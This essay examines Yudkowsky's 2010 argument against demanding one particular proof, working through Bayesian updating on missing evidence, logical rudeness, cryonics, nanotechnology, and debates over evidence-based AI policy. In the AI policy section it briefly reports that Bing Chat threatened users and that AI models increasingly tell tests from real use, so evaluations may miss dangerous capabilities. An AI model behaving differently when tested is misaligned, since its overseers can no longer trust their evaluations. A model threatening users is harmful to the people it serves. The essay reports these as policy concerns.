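# Yudkowsky's Argument Against Demanding One Particular Proof, and Its Use in Debates About AI Risk

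## What the 2010 post says and which debating move it describes

On 15 February 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof* on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that he had founded a year earlier. The post criticizes insisting on one kind of evidence and considering the matter closed when the other side can't supply it. Yudkowsky calls this a demand for particular proof. He thinks it is a mistake in probability theory and discourteous to whoever supplied the other evidence. When the claim is a warning, as with global warming, he thinks demanding particular proof is also a bad way to make decisions. In separate appendices he applied the same reasoning to cryonics, molecular nanotechnology and, very briefly, artificial general intelligence.

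Yudkowsky's main example is a creationist who asks whether anyone has seen an ape species evolve into a human one, and who wants a videotape of it. Biologists have none, and the creationist concludes that this refutes evolution. But if evolution is true, the change happened long before there were cameras, so the tape would be missing whether or not humans descend from apes. The creationist doesn't discuss the evidence that biologists do have, such as fossils and the genes that humans share with chimpanzees.

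Yudkowsky also tells a story, though he did not know whether it was a joke or had really happened. A creationist points to a gap in the fossil record between two species. When someone digs up an intermediate species, the creationist replies that there are now two gaps.

### Four conditions

The post contains no formal definition, but the videotape case has four features that together make up the move:

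1. The demander singles out one piece of evidence as the only one that will do.
2. Nobody could have that evidence at present, even if the claim were true.
3. The demander sets aside the evidence that people do have.
4. The demander treats the missing proof as a refutation, or at least as permission to disbelieve.

All four matter. Much like the creationist, a drug regulator who requires a randomised trial singles out one kind of evidence, gives little weight to laboratory results and grateful patients, and refuses approval when the trial is missing. But the company can run the trial, and if the drug works, the trial will probably show it. So if the company never produces one, the regulator has a reason for doubt.

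Real creationists' demands fit the move less neatly than the videotape example does. One correspondent of Aron Ra (2025), an American campaigner against creationism, wrote that similar DNA does not prove evolution and that biologists must show one species changing into another, "which no one has nor can anyone produce". This seems to fit the move completely. Taken literally, though, the demand is easier to meet than its writer supposed, because botanists have documented new species of goatsbeard, a wildflower, that arose in the north-western United States during the twentieth century. Only the demand to see an ape evolve into a human is impossible to meet. Another creationist, whose comment appears in Why Evolution Is True's *Another creationist drops by to show that there’s no evidence for evolution* (2012), complained that nobody finds giraffes with three-foot necks. Palaeontologists have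 found roughly that in *Samotherium*, an extinct relative of the giraffe.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post pointed out that creationists often demand something evolution rules out, such as a dog giving birth to a cat. A biologist who produced that would have evidence against evolution. The commenter still thought it useful to ask opponents what would convince them, since a bad standard is easier to discuss once someone has stated it. That seems right, and it is compatible with the post, because Yudkowsky objects to what people do when the particular evidence they demanded doesn't appear.

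Evidence can be unobtainable for reasons other than timing. Respectful Insolence (2011), a blog on medicine and pseudoscience, describes people who ask for "just one study" that proves a scientific consensus. No such study exists for evolution, for the germ theory of disease or for the finding that vaccines do not cause autism, and waiting won't produce one. Each consensus rests on many converging lines of evidence.

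### Similar moves

The most similar debating move is shifting the goalposts, and the story of the two gaps is an example of that. The creationist asked for an intermediate fossil, got one, and changed the request. Someone who demands a videotape of human evolution never has to change the request, because no one will ever produce one.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, coined the phrase "isolated demands for rigor" for a standard that a person enforces against one claim and ignores everywhere else. A creationist who rejects evolution for want of footage but accepts Noah's flood without any is both demanding a particular proof and applying that demand inconsistently. A sceptic who wanted footage of everything, including the Roman Empire, would be demanding a particular proof consistently. A dieter who wants randomised trials of every diet but their own is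 making an isolated demand, but for something researchers could supply. Alexander's later post *Varieties Of Argumentative Experience* (2018), which classifies arguments, has a category for "gotchas", short claims that supposedly prove one side can't be right. The videotape question often works as one of these, particularly when the person asking doesn't wait for an answer.

In a 2009 article on denialism in the *European Journal of Public Health*, Pascal Diethelm and Martin McKee listed "impossible expectations" of what research can deliver among five marks of denial. One of their examples is the person who rejects climate science because there are no accurate temperature records from before the invention of the thermometer. This is almost exactly the move Yudkowsky describes. Their term is broader in that it also covers people who want scientific models to be free of uncertainty but name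 no particular piece of evidence. It is also narrower, which I'd guess matters more, because there must be an established science to deny. Yudkowsky extends his complaint to claims that most scientists have never accepted, such as cryonics, and someone who makes the move against cryonics may be reasoning badly but isn't denying a consensus.

### Motives

Yudkowsky thinks that people who demand one particular proof go looking for one the other side can't provide. He attributes this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to handle evidence in whatever way protects a conclusion one already likes. Following the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, he says that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe what they want to believe, but whether it compels them to believe what they don't. Evidence hardly ever compels belief, so people nearly always reject the unwelcome conclusion. A commenter at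 Skeptical Science, a website that answers objections to climate science, was somewhat harsher and alleged bad faith, writing that "creationists demand something they know they can't have".

Yudkowsky guesses that the idea of being "allowed" to disbelieve comes from school. Pupils have to accept what a teacher tells them and repeat it in the test, but they can take or leave another pupil's opinion without being punished. He suggests that people carry this over to evidence in general. They treat only proven claims as something they must accept, and feel free to reject any other claim, however good the reasons for it. Demanding a proof that will never arrive is then a way to make sure they never have to accept the claim.

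Yudkowsky's explanation is neat, but he cites no experiment on people who make such demands, and other explanations are possible. Nick Tarleton suggested in a comment on the post that some people just want not to be fooled. His suggestion deserves weight because swindlers are also good at explaining why the decisive proof can't be had yet, and a person who can't judge a technical argument may sensibly prefer a crude rule to being talked into things. Such a person may still end up with the wrong probability, but they have no cherished belief to protect, so telling them that they are rationalising would be both false and useless.

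### The error in terms of probability

Whatever the demander's motive, Yudkowsky objects that they have skipped a calculation. His objection relies on three terms. A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before considering a piece of evidence. A Bayesian update is the change in that probability which the evidence requires under the laws of probability. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

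For example, humans and chimpanzees both carry a broken copy of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C. If the two species share an ancestor, that is the sort of thing one would expect to find. If they don't, it is an odd coincidence. Suppose someone starts out giving common ancestry a prior of 25 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 3, and judges the shared defect to be nine times as probable if common ancestry is true. The update multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

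$$\frac{1}{3} \times 9 = \frac{3}{1}$$

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75 per cent. A second, independent observation with the same ratio raises the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent. Neither observation was decisive, but together they moved a doubter most of the way to certainty. A person who will accept only a videotape updates on neither observation, and stays at 25 per cent or drops to zero. These numbers are made up, and real evidence is seldom so cleanly independent.

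### Logical rudeness

Yudkowsky thinks this mistake wrongs somebody when it is made in a conversation rather than alone. He calls it "rude", in a sense that goes back to Peter Suber's *Logical rudeness* (1987). Suber, a philosopher, had in mind theories that come with an excuse for not answering critics. Pilgrim, in *Discovering Logical Rudeness*, a former student's account of Suber's essay, gives the example of philosophers who hold that thinking is a disease. They can dismiss anyone who argues with them as showing symptoms, because arguing involves thinking. Pilgrim counts Kant as logically polite because, although he criticized his predecessors savagely, nothing in his system stopped later philosophers from arguing back.

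In the LessWrong wiki entry on the term, Pw201 quotes Suber's summary of the main types, which include dismissing critics with a theory of error or insanity and treating criticism as behaviour to be explained rather than an argument to be answered. According to Suber, rudeness protects the person from having to give in, but it doesn't protect the theory from being false or show that it is false.

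Yudkowsky's *Logical Rudeness* (2010), published shortly before the post on particular proof, extends the term to anything that disrupts the exchange of arguments, however civil the tone. His first example is a real conversation with someone who claimed to be about to build an artificial general intelligence and saw no need to work on making it safe, believing that all AIs would automatically be ethical. When Yudkowsky made headway against that argument, the person switched to saying that the safety problem was too hard anyway, and when he argued against that, switched back. Yudkowsky also considers it rude to weaken a claim under pressure without admitting it, or to offer a reason that isn't one's real reason, so that the other person wastes time refuting it.

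Demanding particular proof fits this wider sense much better than Suber's, since creationism doesn't require anyone to ask for videotapes. The demand is rude because it dismisses other people's work. A later version of the wiki entry, by Pw201, Yudkowsky and Nesov, gives the example of biologists who took great trouble to dig up fossils and then met someone who would accept only a tape. Finding evidence and working out what it implies for a case nobody has observed takes effort. Someone who has done that has done the best anyone could do for the doubter, who then throws the work away unexamined. Yudkowsky also thinks the demander is mistaken about what the other side owes. The demander talks like a creditor who was supposed to be brought the tape, didn't get it, and is therefore under no obligation. Yudkowsky's answer, which gives the post its title, is that even if arguing does create such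 debts, the other side owes arguments, not that particular proof.

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of motivated reasoning explains why someone demands a particular proof, and Suber lists explaining criticism instead of answering it as a form of rudeness. The post avoids this because it also answers the demand with the probability argument, but someone who quotes only the diagnosis at a sceptic is being rude in Suber's sense.

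### Cryonics and nanotechnology

Evolution is an easy case because almost everyone who reads LessWrong already accepts it. The appendices take up claims that are much more open to doubt. One is cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. People often say they will take it seriously when somebody revives a patient. Yudkowsky replies that cryonics depends on preservation becoming possible before revival does. Preserving a patient takes liquid nitrogen and chemicals that limit ice damage, which already exist, but reviving one would probably take machinery that can repair tissue molecule by molecule, which nobody has. So even if today's patients could one day be revived, no one should expect to see a revival now. He credits Xiaoguang "Mike" Li with comparing the demand for a revival to a traveller's refusal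 to board a plane until it has arrived at its destination.

Cryonicists can offer an extrapolation from known biology and experiments on preservation. In 2009, Gregory Fahy and colleagues reported that they had cooled a rabbit's kidney to a glass-like state, rewarmed it and transplanted it, and that it then kept the animal alive without a second kidney. This is real evidence that an organ can survive preservation, but much weaker evidence that a person could be revived. A kidney works if enough of its cells do, whereas a brain would also have to keep whatever physical structure holds a person's memories, and the experiment had no bearing on whether anyone will ever build the repair machinery. A commenter on the appendices also worried that dementia or strokes destroy much of the information stored in many people's brains long before they stop breathing. Someone who considers all this and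 concludes that cryonics has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working has not demanded particular proof. They have looked at the evidence, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, and the argument doesn't settle how strong that evidence is.

Skeptics of molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble products atom by atom, similarly demand to see a working nanomachine. Yudkowsky answers that if such machines were possible but still decades away, none would exist yet. The available evidence was theoretical. The engineer Eric Drexler spent about six years on *Nanosystems*, a book that works through the basic physics, and Robert Freitas went on to design and simulate molecular devices and look for ways to make them. Yudkowsky then points out that living cells already contain working examples, namely ATP synthase, a rotating molecular motor, and the ribosome, which assembles proteins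 from genetic instructions. He predicts that anyone who hears this will immediately add a condition that excludes these examples, which would turn the demand for particular proof into ordinary shifting of the goalposts.

But there are respectable reasons not to be satisfied with the ribosome. It works in water with a limited set of building blocks, and Drexler's machines were supposed to do far more. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms one at a time. A commenter under the appendices argued that evolution has had over a billion years to improve on the machinery of cells, so anything much better would probably have appeared by now if it were possible. Others replied that evolution never produced steel, wheels or transistors, and that the forces holding proteins together are much weaker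 than the chemical bonds Drexler planned to use. All of these people formed a view without waiting for a working nanomachine.

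## What a missing proof does and does not show

Someone who demands a particular proof can get the probabilities wrong in two ways. Call the disputed claim H, the evidence people already have E1, E2 and E3, and the proof the demander wants X. One error is to throw away E1, E2 and E3 because X is unknown. Yudkowsky's reply is that anyone who knows those three things, and doesn't know X, should give H the probability

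$$P(H \mid E_1, E_2, E_3)$$

which means the probability of H given E1, E2 and E3. Learning X might change the answer, but not knowing it is no reason to go back to the prior. The other error is to treat the absence of X as a refutation of H.

Suppose H has a prior of 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the three pieces of evidence are independent, with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 4. The update is

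$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = \frac{6}{1}$$

and odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86 per cent. The demander would stay at 20 per cent or drop to zero. But it would also be wrong to say that a missing X never matters, and Yudkowsky had argued as much himself.

### The time camera

Three years before the post on particular proof, in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Yudkowsky pointed out that if seeing X would raise the probability of H, then failing to see X has to lower it. This follows because the present probability of H is a weighted average of what it would be after seeing X and what it would be after not seeing X (the sign ¬ means "not"):

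$$P(H) = P(H \mid X)\,P(X) + P(H \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)$$

If one of a test's two possible results would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the other must lower it. The philosopher Michael Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the risk principle, because nobody can run a test that might support a hypothesis without risking a result that counts against it.

Yudkowsky thinks that the lack of a video of apes evolving into humans doesn't justify even a small update against evolution. This seems to be a problem for him, because such a video would be strong evidence for evolution, so its absence should count at least slightly against it. In the first of the 2010 appendices, he says that conceding a small update would do little harm, since true claims often have some weak evidence against them and the rest of the evidence can outweigh it.

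To show why, he imagines a time camera, a device that can record the distant past. If there were one, and evolution were true, someone would have the video. If evolution were false, nobody would:

$$P(\text{Video} \mid \text{Evolution}, \text{Camera}) \approx 1$$

$$P(\text{Video} \mid \neg\text{Evolution}, \text{Camera}) \approx 0$$

So in a world with time cameras, the creationist would have a good point, and the missing video would be strong evidence against evolution. In a world without them, there is no video whether or not evolution is true:

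$$P(\text{Video} \mid \text{Evolution}, \neg\text{Camera}) \approx P(\text{Video} \mid \neg\text{Evolution}, \neg\text{Camera}) \approx 0$$

The absence of the video is then equally probable either way. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them where they were:

$$P(\text{Evolution} \mid \neg\text{Video}, \neg\text{Camera}) = P(\text{Evolution} \mid \neg\text{Camera})$$

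Statisticians call this screening off. Once someone knows that there is no camera, the missing video has nothing more to tell them about evolution.

The next step in the derivation is to decide whether the lack of a time camera is itself evidence against evolution. Yudkowsky sees no reason why it would be, because natural selection doesn't depend on anyone inventing one. P(Evolution | ¬Camera) therefore equals P(Evolution), and the missing camera shouldn't change the creationist's estimate.

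None of this contradicts the theorem. Someone who didn't know whether time cameras exist, and heard only that nobody has the video, couldn't tell whether it was missing because evolution is false or because no one could have filmed it. They should lower the probability of evolution somewhat. But the creationist, like everyone who asks for the video, already knows that there are no time cameras.

### Weak evidence and no evidence

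The same reasoning applies to H, which had a probability of 86 per cent. Suppose X never appears if H is false. Then the more often X would have appeared if H were true, the more its absence lowers the probability of H.

| Chance that X would have appeared if H were true | Likelihood ratio of its absence | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 86% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 23% |

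The creationist's video belongs in the top row, and a randomised trial that a drug company could easily have run belongs near the bottom. Even in the bottom row, H is still slightly above its prior of 20 per cent, because the evidence for it multiplies the odds by 24 and the missing X divides them by only 20. Someone who ignored E1, E2 and E3 would put H at about 1 per cent.

The middle row can also illustrate screening off. Suppose the 50 per cent is the chance that an instrument capable of recording X exists, and that the instrument would certainly have recorded X if H were true. A person who learns only that X is missing lowers their probability of H from 86 to 75 per cent. If they then learn that no such instrument exists, they should return to 86 per cent, but if they learn that one does, they should drop to zero.

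Most real cases fall between the rows. *Absence of Evidence Is Not Evidence of Absence as a Limit*, a LessWrong post from 2023, works through the algebra for a suspect who doesn't confess. Suppose a guilty suspect is a hundred times as likely to confess as an innocent one. If half of guilty suspects confess, silence roughly doubles the odds of innocence. If only one guilty suspect in a hundred confesses, silence raises those odds by about 1 per cent. A confession would be equally strong evidence of guilt in both cases, but the update from its absence approaches zero as confessions become rarer.

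A common slogan holds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Matthew Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an 1895 dispute over boulders in England that didn't match the local rock. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them there. Henry Howorth, who thought Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors, asked where the glacier had left its moraine, the ridge of debris that marks where a glacier stopped. Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan and credited it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell argued that the sea had never covered the land, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities" and hadn't. This contradicted the slogan credited to him, but he was right to count the missing traces as evidence, because signs of a sea are hard to miss.

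The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan carefully in a 2009 paper, using the question of whether failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they have no common ancestor. If they do have one and evolution is gradual, intermediate animals must have existed. If they don't, such animals may or may not have existed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a one in five chance that intermediates existed without a common ancestor, and that an expedition has a 5 per cent chance of finding a fossil of one if they did exist. The expedition succeeds 5 per cent of the time if there was a common ancestor and 1 per cent of the time if there wasn't, so finding the fossil multiplies the odds of common ancestry by five. It fails 95 per cent of the time if there was a common ancestor and 99 per cent of the time if there wasn't, so failing to find the fossil lowers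 the odds by only about 4 per cent.

Sober and Yudkowsky agree on the main point, that a missing observation counts against a claim only to the extent that the claim led us to expect it. Both also think the slogan is literally false in cases like this one. Sober adds that when the difference is small, "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference".

Sober and Yudkowsky differ partly in method. Sober uses the law of likelihood, according to which an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable. The law measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another without requiring a prior, but without a prior it can't establish that anyone should be 86 per cent confident of H. They also discuss different cases. Sober treats a gap in the fossil record as weak evidence because palaeontologists can dig for fossils, while Yudkowsky treats the missing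 video as no evidence because nobody can film the distant past.

The distinction matters because weak evidence adds up. If a hundred expeditions each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the intermediate, and all of them failed, the odds of common ancestry would fall by a factor of about 135. A hundred people reporting that they have no video of the Pliocene would not change the odds. (Real expeditions are less independent, because they will all miss an animal that lived where hardly anything fossilises.) Troy Nunley, in *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober’s Defense of Common Ancestry*, accepts common ancestry but argues that Sober fails to address the fossil record's most serious challenge to it. In 2007, Yudkowsky held that fossil gaps matter little when there are many strong observations on the other side, and that it is time to worry only when there are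 no positive observations at all.

Strevens raises a difficulty that affects Yudkowsky as much as Sober. The chances of fossilisation and discovery cancel out of the likelihood ratio when someone finds an intermediate fossil, as in the example above, where 5 per cent against 1 per cent gave five to one, but they don't cancel when nobody finds one. The size of the update then depends on guesses about where the animal lived, how it died and how well people searched, and experts will guess differently. They can agree that the failure counts against the intermediate and still not know whether to conclude that it never existed or that they haven't looked hard enough. Strevens suggests that scientists use the slogan to mean that a failed search gives people reasons for doubt, but not the kind of evidence on which everyone must agree. He concedes that this may go too far, since it implies that a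 fruitless search, however long, would never count as scientific evidence unless it had covered every possible place.

The time camera example avoids this difficulty because everyone agrees that the chance of a video is zero. In most disputes, the two sides disagree about which row of the table applies.

It also matters whether anyone has looked for the proof. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, another LessWrong post, points out that "there is no evidence of Bigfoot" could mean that explorers searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched. Only the first counts against Bigfoot. Strevens similarly disregards an expedition whose truck broke down on the way to the fossil fields, because it never searched.

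### When the missing evidence has an excuse

Yudkowsky's derivation works only if the lack of a time camera is equally likely whether or not evolution is true. A commenter on the appendices noticed that this isn't exactly so. There is a minuscule chance that evolution is false and plotters are hiding the evidence from everyone, in which case they would also have to hide time cameras. So the lack of cameras must raise the probability of the plot by a minuscule amount.

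Even when there is a good reason why a proof can't be obtained, its unavailability can be evidence against the claim. A medium who holds séances in the dark can truthfully explain that photographs are impossible without light. Once we know the room was dark, the missing photograph is no further evidence. But fraudulent mediums need the dark more than genuine ones would. If every fraud insisted on darkness and only one in four genuine mediums did, the darkness alone would divide the odds that the medium is genuine by four. Anyone who uses Yudkowsky's argument therefore has to explain both why the proof is unobtainable and why it would be just as unobtainable if the claim were false.

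Such explanations can often be checked. Brewer describes a dispute about when the Earth's plates began to move. Certain rocks, such as blueschist, seem to form only where one plate slides under another, and geologists find almost none older than a billion years. The geologist Robert Stern infers that modern plate movement started about a billion years ago. Others reply that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the older rocks, or that blueschist couldn't form under earlier conditions. Stern answers that erosion should affect each kind of rock differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together.

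Brewer argues that geologists should treat the missing rocks as evidence, even though traces that old are never very likely to survive, because this pushes them to find out why the rocks are missing. That is a good reason to study erosion, but it hardly seems a reason to believe that the plates were not moving. The persuasive part of Stern's case is the argument that the rocks would have survived, so geologists should have expected to find them.

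Some theories include an explanation for why the expected evidence is missing. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified in favour of removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that a fifth column, a secret organisation of saboteurs, was waiting for the right moment. Yudkowsky objected in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that a fifth column might hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column, so the absence of sabotage was evidence against one. Warren would surely have taken actual sabotage as evidence of a fifth column too, but sabotage and its absence can't both make a fifth column more likely.

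A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a later LessWrong discussion of the post, improved on this by distinguishing an active fifth column from one that is lying low. Suppose the priors are 80 per cent for no fifth column, 10 for an active one and 10 for a hidden one, and that an active one would have committed sabotage by now nine times out of ten. After a winter without sabotage, the probabilities are about 88, 1 and 11 per cent. The probability of a hidden fifth column rises slightly because the active one has lost nearly all its probability, but a hidden one remains one-eighth as likely as none.

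Warren could fairly have said that if there was a fifth column, it was probably hiding, but he couldn't use the absence of sabotage as evidence that there was one. When a theory predicts that no evidence for it will be found, finding none doesn't refute it, but doesn't support it over the simpler alternative that there is nothing to find. Another commenter suggested that Warren might have been relying on secret intelligence about Japanese spies. In that case the intelligence was the evidence, and his argument from the absence of sabotage added nothing to it.

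### When the best available evidence is weak

Avoiding both errors doesn't oblige anyone to believe the claim. David Balan pointed out in a comment on the 2010 post that people may have supplied the best evidence anyone could obtain and still be far from making their case, and Yudkowsky agreed. In the example above, the evidence raised the probability of H to 86 per cent only because it started at 20 per cent. If it had started at one in a million, the same evidence would have raised it to about one in 42,000, and a doubter who had considered all of the evidence could still reasonably disbelieve H.

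The complaint about logical rudeness relies heavily on how hard the other side has worked. Six years of effort may entitle someone to a careful reading, but it doesn't measure how strongly the evidence supports their claim. If the decisive proof is unobtainable, its absence doesn't change how probable the other evidence makes the claim, and that probability may be far too low to justify belief.

A commenter on the appendices recommended asking doubters what would convince them, which is useful partly because the answer shows where they disagree. Doubters who want the video have misjudged what evidence to expect. Those who want something that might well exist by now have raised a fair question about how likely it was to turn up. Others have no objection to the available evidence but say they started from a probability of one in a million. They disagree about the prior, so explaining why the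 video is missing won't change their minds.

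## When waiting for proof is a bad decision

Someone who gets the probabilities right still has to decide what to do while the proof is missing. Yudkowsky's example in the 2010 post is global warming. Anyone who wants conclusive proof of how much the world will warm by 2100 can wait until 2100 and read the thermometers, but by then it will be too late to prevent the warming. So when a claim, if true, would require acting soon, Yudkowsky thinks people have to do their best with the evidence they can already get.

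Nobody has tested global warming by running a fifty-year experiment on a second Earth, but physicists know that carbon dioxide traps heat, so they would expect adding more of it to warm the planet. On Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists, the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider explained that strict frequentists can't have proof about the late twenty-first century in advance, because they derive probabilities only from direct observations of the thing in question.

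A house fire is a more everyday example. Someone who smells smoke at night could refuse to call the fire brigade until they see flames, and then wait for still stronger proof. The evidence improves with each delay, but more of the house burns. Hardly anyone would defend waiting here, but this is an easy case because a phone call costs almost nothing, while cutting the world's carbon emissions costs a great deal.

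Some commenters on the post raised objections of this kind. taw separated the truth of a claim from the merit of a policy. Someone can be certain that humans are warming the planet and still think that a particular subsidy isn't worth the money. jpet noted that both sides appeal to caution. One side doesn't want to risk the climate and the other doesn't want to risk the economy, so "better safe than sorry" is no reason to prefer either.

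BenAlbahari complained that the post passed over what expert sceptics were really disputing, which was feedbacks, the changes in water vapour, clouds and ice that amplify or dampen the initial warming. Without feedbacks, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by only a little over 1 °C. The criticism is fair, because these sceptics were asking for evidence that researchers could supply without waiting until 2100. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely warming from a doubling at 2 to 4.5 °C, and by 2021 it had narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C. Much of what researchers found about feedbacks went against these sceptics.

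### The price of waiting

Decision theorists use a standard measure, the value of information, to work out whether waiting is worthwhile. It is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real and would cost 100 if it is. A precaution costs 5 and removes 80 per cent of the loss. Someone who never acts has an expected cost of 10. Someone who acts now pays 5 for certain and still has a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, so their expected cost is

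$$5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 7$$

If they could find out immediately whether the danger was real, they would buy the precaution only if it was, and the expected cost would fall to 0.1 × (5 + 20) = 2.5. The information would therefore be worth 4.5. But information usually takes time to arrive, and a late precaution may work less well. If it removes only a fraction r of the loss, waiting for certainty has an expected cost of

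$$0.1 \times (5 + 100(1 - r))$$

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never act | 10 |
| Act now | 7 |
| Wait, if late action removes 60% of the loss | 4.5 |
| Wait, if late action removes 35% of the loss | 7 |
| Wait, if late action removes 20% of the loss | 8.5 |

The break-even point is 35 per cent. Above it, waiting is the better decision, even for someone who knows the danger might be real. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how much late action can still achieve. In his example, late action can achieve almost nothing because the doubter waits until 2100. A government that waited five years for better estimates of feedbacks would lose much less.

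With these figures, acting now beats never acting only if the danger has more than about a 6 per cent chance of being real. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, about one chance in 1,600 would be enough. People who fear human extinction often argue that a large enough harm justifies acting on a small probability. Their case therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million.

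### Evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice over AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. By late 2025, the evidence was robust for harms from AI-generated media, but researchers had to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future capabilities. The report, which drew on more than 100 experts, doesn't recommend a policy.

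In the United States, people on both sides of the dispute support "evidence-based policy" but often disagree about how much evidence a rule needs. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, point out that a 2021 Biden administration memorandum committed federal agencies to evidence-based decisions, and that the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and issued its own order on "gold standard science". In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

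Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from getting the evidence. They think the available evidence is biased towards dangers that are easy to measure, have happened before and don't embarrass the companies that know about them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones, and the engineers' good record made it easier for them to neglect the warnings.

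They also compare recent calls for more evidence with older ones from the tobacco and fossil fuel debates, and ask readers to guess which is which. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Both statements sound much like the letter about SB 1047.

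*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after the veto, describes how tobacco firms paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. It also describes how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

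These precedents show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but they are weaker evidence that it is one in the case of AI. The case against smoking was already strong by 1965, so the doctor who wanted more evidence was disregarding much of what existed. The examples are also selected because people remember the warnings that came true, and a fair comparison would include false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the tobacco and oil companies' motives to AI developers.

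Casper and colleagues also point out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't answer the article's argument, and treating it as an answer would be logically rude in Suber's sense.

Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Companies therefore don't seem to be capturing regulators by sending them large numbers of favourable studies. However, the researchers didn't measure whose comments changed the rules, and a company can influence policy in private.

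### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use, while process regulation limits how they go about it, such as by making them keep records. Ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner, because these help reduce the ignorance. They propose fifteen aims that don't require anyone to decide beforehand which danger is real, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

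In terms of the example above, such rules can make waiting less dangerous. Suppose late action would remove only 20 per cent of the loss, so that waiting costs 8.5 and acting now costs 7. If reporting rules cost 0.5 and reveal the danger early enough for the precaution to remove 50 per cent, the expected cost of waiting falls to

$$0.5 + 0.1 \times (5 + 50) = 6$$

which is better than either. The figures are invented, and the rules would be a waste of money if the reports revealed nothing or nobody acted on them. Bengio and colleagues give one reason to worry about this. AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could carry out every required test and still miss a dangerous capability.

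Two objections to the fifteen aims are that they would burden developers and that they could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer the first by noting that large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to do some of the most burdensome things on the list. That may not reassure smaller companies that have made no such promises. Their answer to the second is more convincing: if the reports persuaded legislators to pass stricter rules, the legislators would be acting on evidence, as advocates of evidence-based policy say they should.

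Bommasani and colleagues reach similar recommendations, although Bommasani was the lead author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise. Bommasani's group argues that evidence includes theory, simulations and historical comparisons as well as observed harms. They write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. They also think early chances to act can disappear. Researchers had warned about weak computer security long before 1988, when a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of machines on the internet within a day. Governments responded to individual incidents while the internet grew, and its insecure design became very hard to change.

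The nuclear example is a weaker guide to AI than it looks. Physicists could predict what a bomb would do because they had a well-tested theory of fission and had measured the relevant quantities. Critics of the case for AI catastrophe say its defenders have no comparable theory or measurements.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this criticism at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that concrete evidence of an extinction risk might come too late. But they argue that governments can't act on every imagined danger, and note that governments spend little on defending the planet from aliens. If someone announced an 80 per cent chance of an alien landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should do the same for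 AI.

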